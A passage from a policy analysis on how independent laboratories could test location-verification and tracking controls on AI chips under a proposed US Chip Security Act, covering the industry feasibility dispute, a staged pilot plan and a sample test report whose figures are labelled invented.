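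Manufacturers should test their own products, but a regulator can't rely on those tests alone. NVIDIA has created a chief compliance officer role that reports to chief executive Jensen Huang and the board, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That may give compliance staff more influence, but they still work for the company that sells the chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying when he said he had counted all of Megaspeed's chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her accusation is unproven, but an outside count would have left much less room for dispute.

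The US cryptographic-module programme, which issues FIPS 140-3 certificates, and Common Criteria are more independent. Accredited laboratories do the testing, and government bodies review it before issuing certificates. But the manufacturer generally chooses and pays the laboratory, and also has a large say in what the laboratory tests. Some Common Criteria laboratories have long experience of attacking smart cards, which, like AI chips with location controls, may be in the attacker's hands. These laboratories would need to adapt their methods to a much larger chip.

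The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, has a faster firmware-review scheme called S.A.F.E. A manufacturer hires an approved security company, which reviews a firmware release and issues a short report tied to that release's digital fingerprint. This is a good model for checking frequent updates. But the scheme is mainly meant to protect data-centre owners from bad firmware, so reviewers would need new instructions to treat the owner as a possible attacker.

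National laboratories are best suited to carry out the physical attacks and staged diversions. They can work with classified information about smugglers, and Los Alamos and Argonne have already done this sort of work on seals. Checking for backdoors would still require a second laboratory that foreign buyers trust.

A bounty attracts people whom officials wouldn't have thought to hire. It works best after the other tests, when the obvious flaws are gone. An organiser offering a $1 million prize can't outbid a smuggling network that stands to make $10,000 on each of 10,000 chips, but many researchers wouldn't sell what they find to smugglers at any price. The cost of the hardware is a bigger obstacle, so the organiser would have to lend chips or provide remote access to them.

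No single organisation scores well on every criterion. The Commerce Department could set the rules and choose the testers, and manufacturers could pay into a common fund so that none pays its own examiner. A national laboratory would lead the attacks and the diversion exercise, an accredited laboratory would examine the root of trust, and a firmware reviewer would check each update.

### The dispute over feasibility

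Critics of the Chip Security Act doubt that anything is ready to test. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Supporters reply that the industry is demanding evidence while blocking the deployment that would provide it. The CAIS Action Fund adds that delay is dangerous, citing an estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024.

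NVIDIA's own view is hard to establish. Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with NVIDIA's representatives, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), they never put this in writing and NVIDIA has not confirmed it. The CAIS Action Fund also quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays a different account from Semafor, in which former congressional staff recalled NVIDIA saying in 2025 that locating chips would require entirely new technology and that the tracking would still be easy to spoof.

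In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Foster said that the technology for location checks was readily available and that much of it was already in NVIDIA's chips, and independent experts agreed. This is good evidence that manufacturers can build a location check, but it doesn't show how the check would perform against a smuggler. Foster's account is hard to reconcile with the claim about new technology but compatible with the claim about spoofing, since a check that is easy to build can also be easy to fool.

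Ansari's readiness ratings have a similar limit, because a mechanism counts as currently deployable if a functional prototype or production system exists, whether or not anyone has attacked it. Ansari does rate classifiers that recognise AI training as deployable now if users cooperate, but only near-term if users disguise their work. The dispute over location checks would be easier to follow if both sides also distinguished between cooperative and evasive users.

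Hoefer objects that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale. The June text doesn't require real-time tracking, and periodic checks would produce little traffic. If each check took 100 timed exchanges, checking 100,000 chips daily would average about 116 exchanges a second across all the landmarks combined. The harder problems of scale are unfamiliar networks, incomplete sales records and the staff time that false alarms take up. Hoefer also objects that a chip's location means little without its context, which is a good reason to test the registry along with the chips.

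### How a staged pilot could answer both sides

A pilot could start small and grow towards the scale the trade associations want, but only if the control met the pass marks for each stage. The dates below assume the Act becomes law in mid-December 2026.

| Stage | Chips | What happens | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2027 | 500 at cooperative sites in several countries | Design review; measurement of false alarms | Few honest chips fail, and reviewers find no easy bypass |
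| April–June 2027 | The same chips, plus spares for the laboratory | Attacks, false location claims and mock diversions | The control meets its marks, or the manufacturer has repaired the flaws |
| July–December 2027 | 10,000 or more, including some in high-risk countries | Regular checks, with officials investigating real alerts | Commerce publishes the results before issuing its final rule |

The second stage would end just before Commerce's first report to Congress is due, and the third would end around the deadline for the final rule. The schedule is tight, and the laboratory work would probably continue into the third stage.

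A pilot could draw its participants from NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, which already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. To test location, the pilot would also need fresh challenges sent from landmarks that neither NVIDIA nor the chip's owner controlled, and a reply signed by the GPU itself.

During the pilot, a failed check would lead to questions or an inspection but no automatic penalty, which addresses the industry's reasonable fear of being punished based on an untested system. The pilot also addresses the catch-22, because deployment would begin within weeks and could generate real leads while testing continued. If NVIDIA still thinks location checks are easy to spoof, it could show the testers how. A successful demonstration would support its position better than lobbying, and the manufacturers could then try to fix the flaw.

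Both sides should commit to the pass marks before the first stage. The trade associations would have to specify which results would satisfy them, so that they couldn't keep asking for a larger trial. Supporters would have to accept that the control might fail, in which case Commerce could fall back on inspections, which the Act already counts as a mechanism. CSET would at first let each responsible company choose its own form of verification. That could produce useful ideas, but Commerce could compare the results only if every company's system faced the same tests.

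### What to publish, and a sample result

Under the June text, Commerce's reports to Congress must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The public part should include the error rates, the cost of defeating the control and the date the result expires. Instructions for an attack should go in a restricted file. If Commerce put the failed tests in the annex and published only the successes, smugglers might learn about the failures before honest buyers.

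A one-page result might look like the table below, in which the control, the chip and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Control | HarbourCheck 2.1, a delay-based location check for the K5 chip |
| Scope | K5 chips with firmware 2.1.4, their servers, 60 landmarks in six Southeast Asian countries, signing keys, registry and alert office |
| Not tested | The chip factory, chips diverted before first use, remote rental |
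| Adversary | A smuggling network with 5,000 chips, full control of its servers and local network, $3 million and six months; not a state |
| Effort spent | Two teams of four for six months; 60 chips, of which 19 were ruined |
| Finding: added delay | 0 of 320 false claims passed, so the rate is probably below 1 per cent. Meets the 1 per cent mark |
| Finding: private fast link | 0 of 60 false claims passed, so the rate could be as high as 5 per cent. Too few trials for the 1 per cent mark |
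| Finding: false alarms | 1 of 250 honest connections flagged in a month, so the rate is probably below 2 per cent. Meets the 2 per cent mark |
| Finding: staged diversion | 17 of 20 alerts reached a responsible official within seven days. Meets the mark of 16 |
| Finding: key protection | One team copied a chip's key, using physical access and a laboratory. At 5,000 chips, the attack would cost about $6,600 per chip (range $4,800–$11,200). Fails the $15,000 mark. The manufacturer can't repair existing chips but will revoke exposed keys |
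| Finding: signing process | One employee could approve firmware alone. The manufacturer now requires two, and a retest found no way around this |
| Permitted use | Choosing which sites to inspect. Not sufficient for relaxing export rules or suspending a customer |
| Residual risk | Copied keys, private fast links, state attackers and methods that neither team found |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2029, one year after testing; earlier if the code for keys, start-up or updates changes, or if someone finds a cheaper attack |
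| Public | Everything on this page |
| Restricted | Attack methods, source code and details of unrepaired flaws |
| Classified | Intelligence about smugglers and state laboratories |
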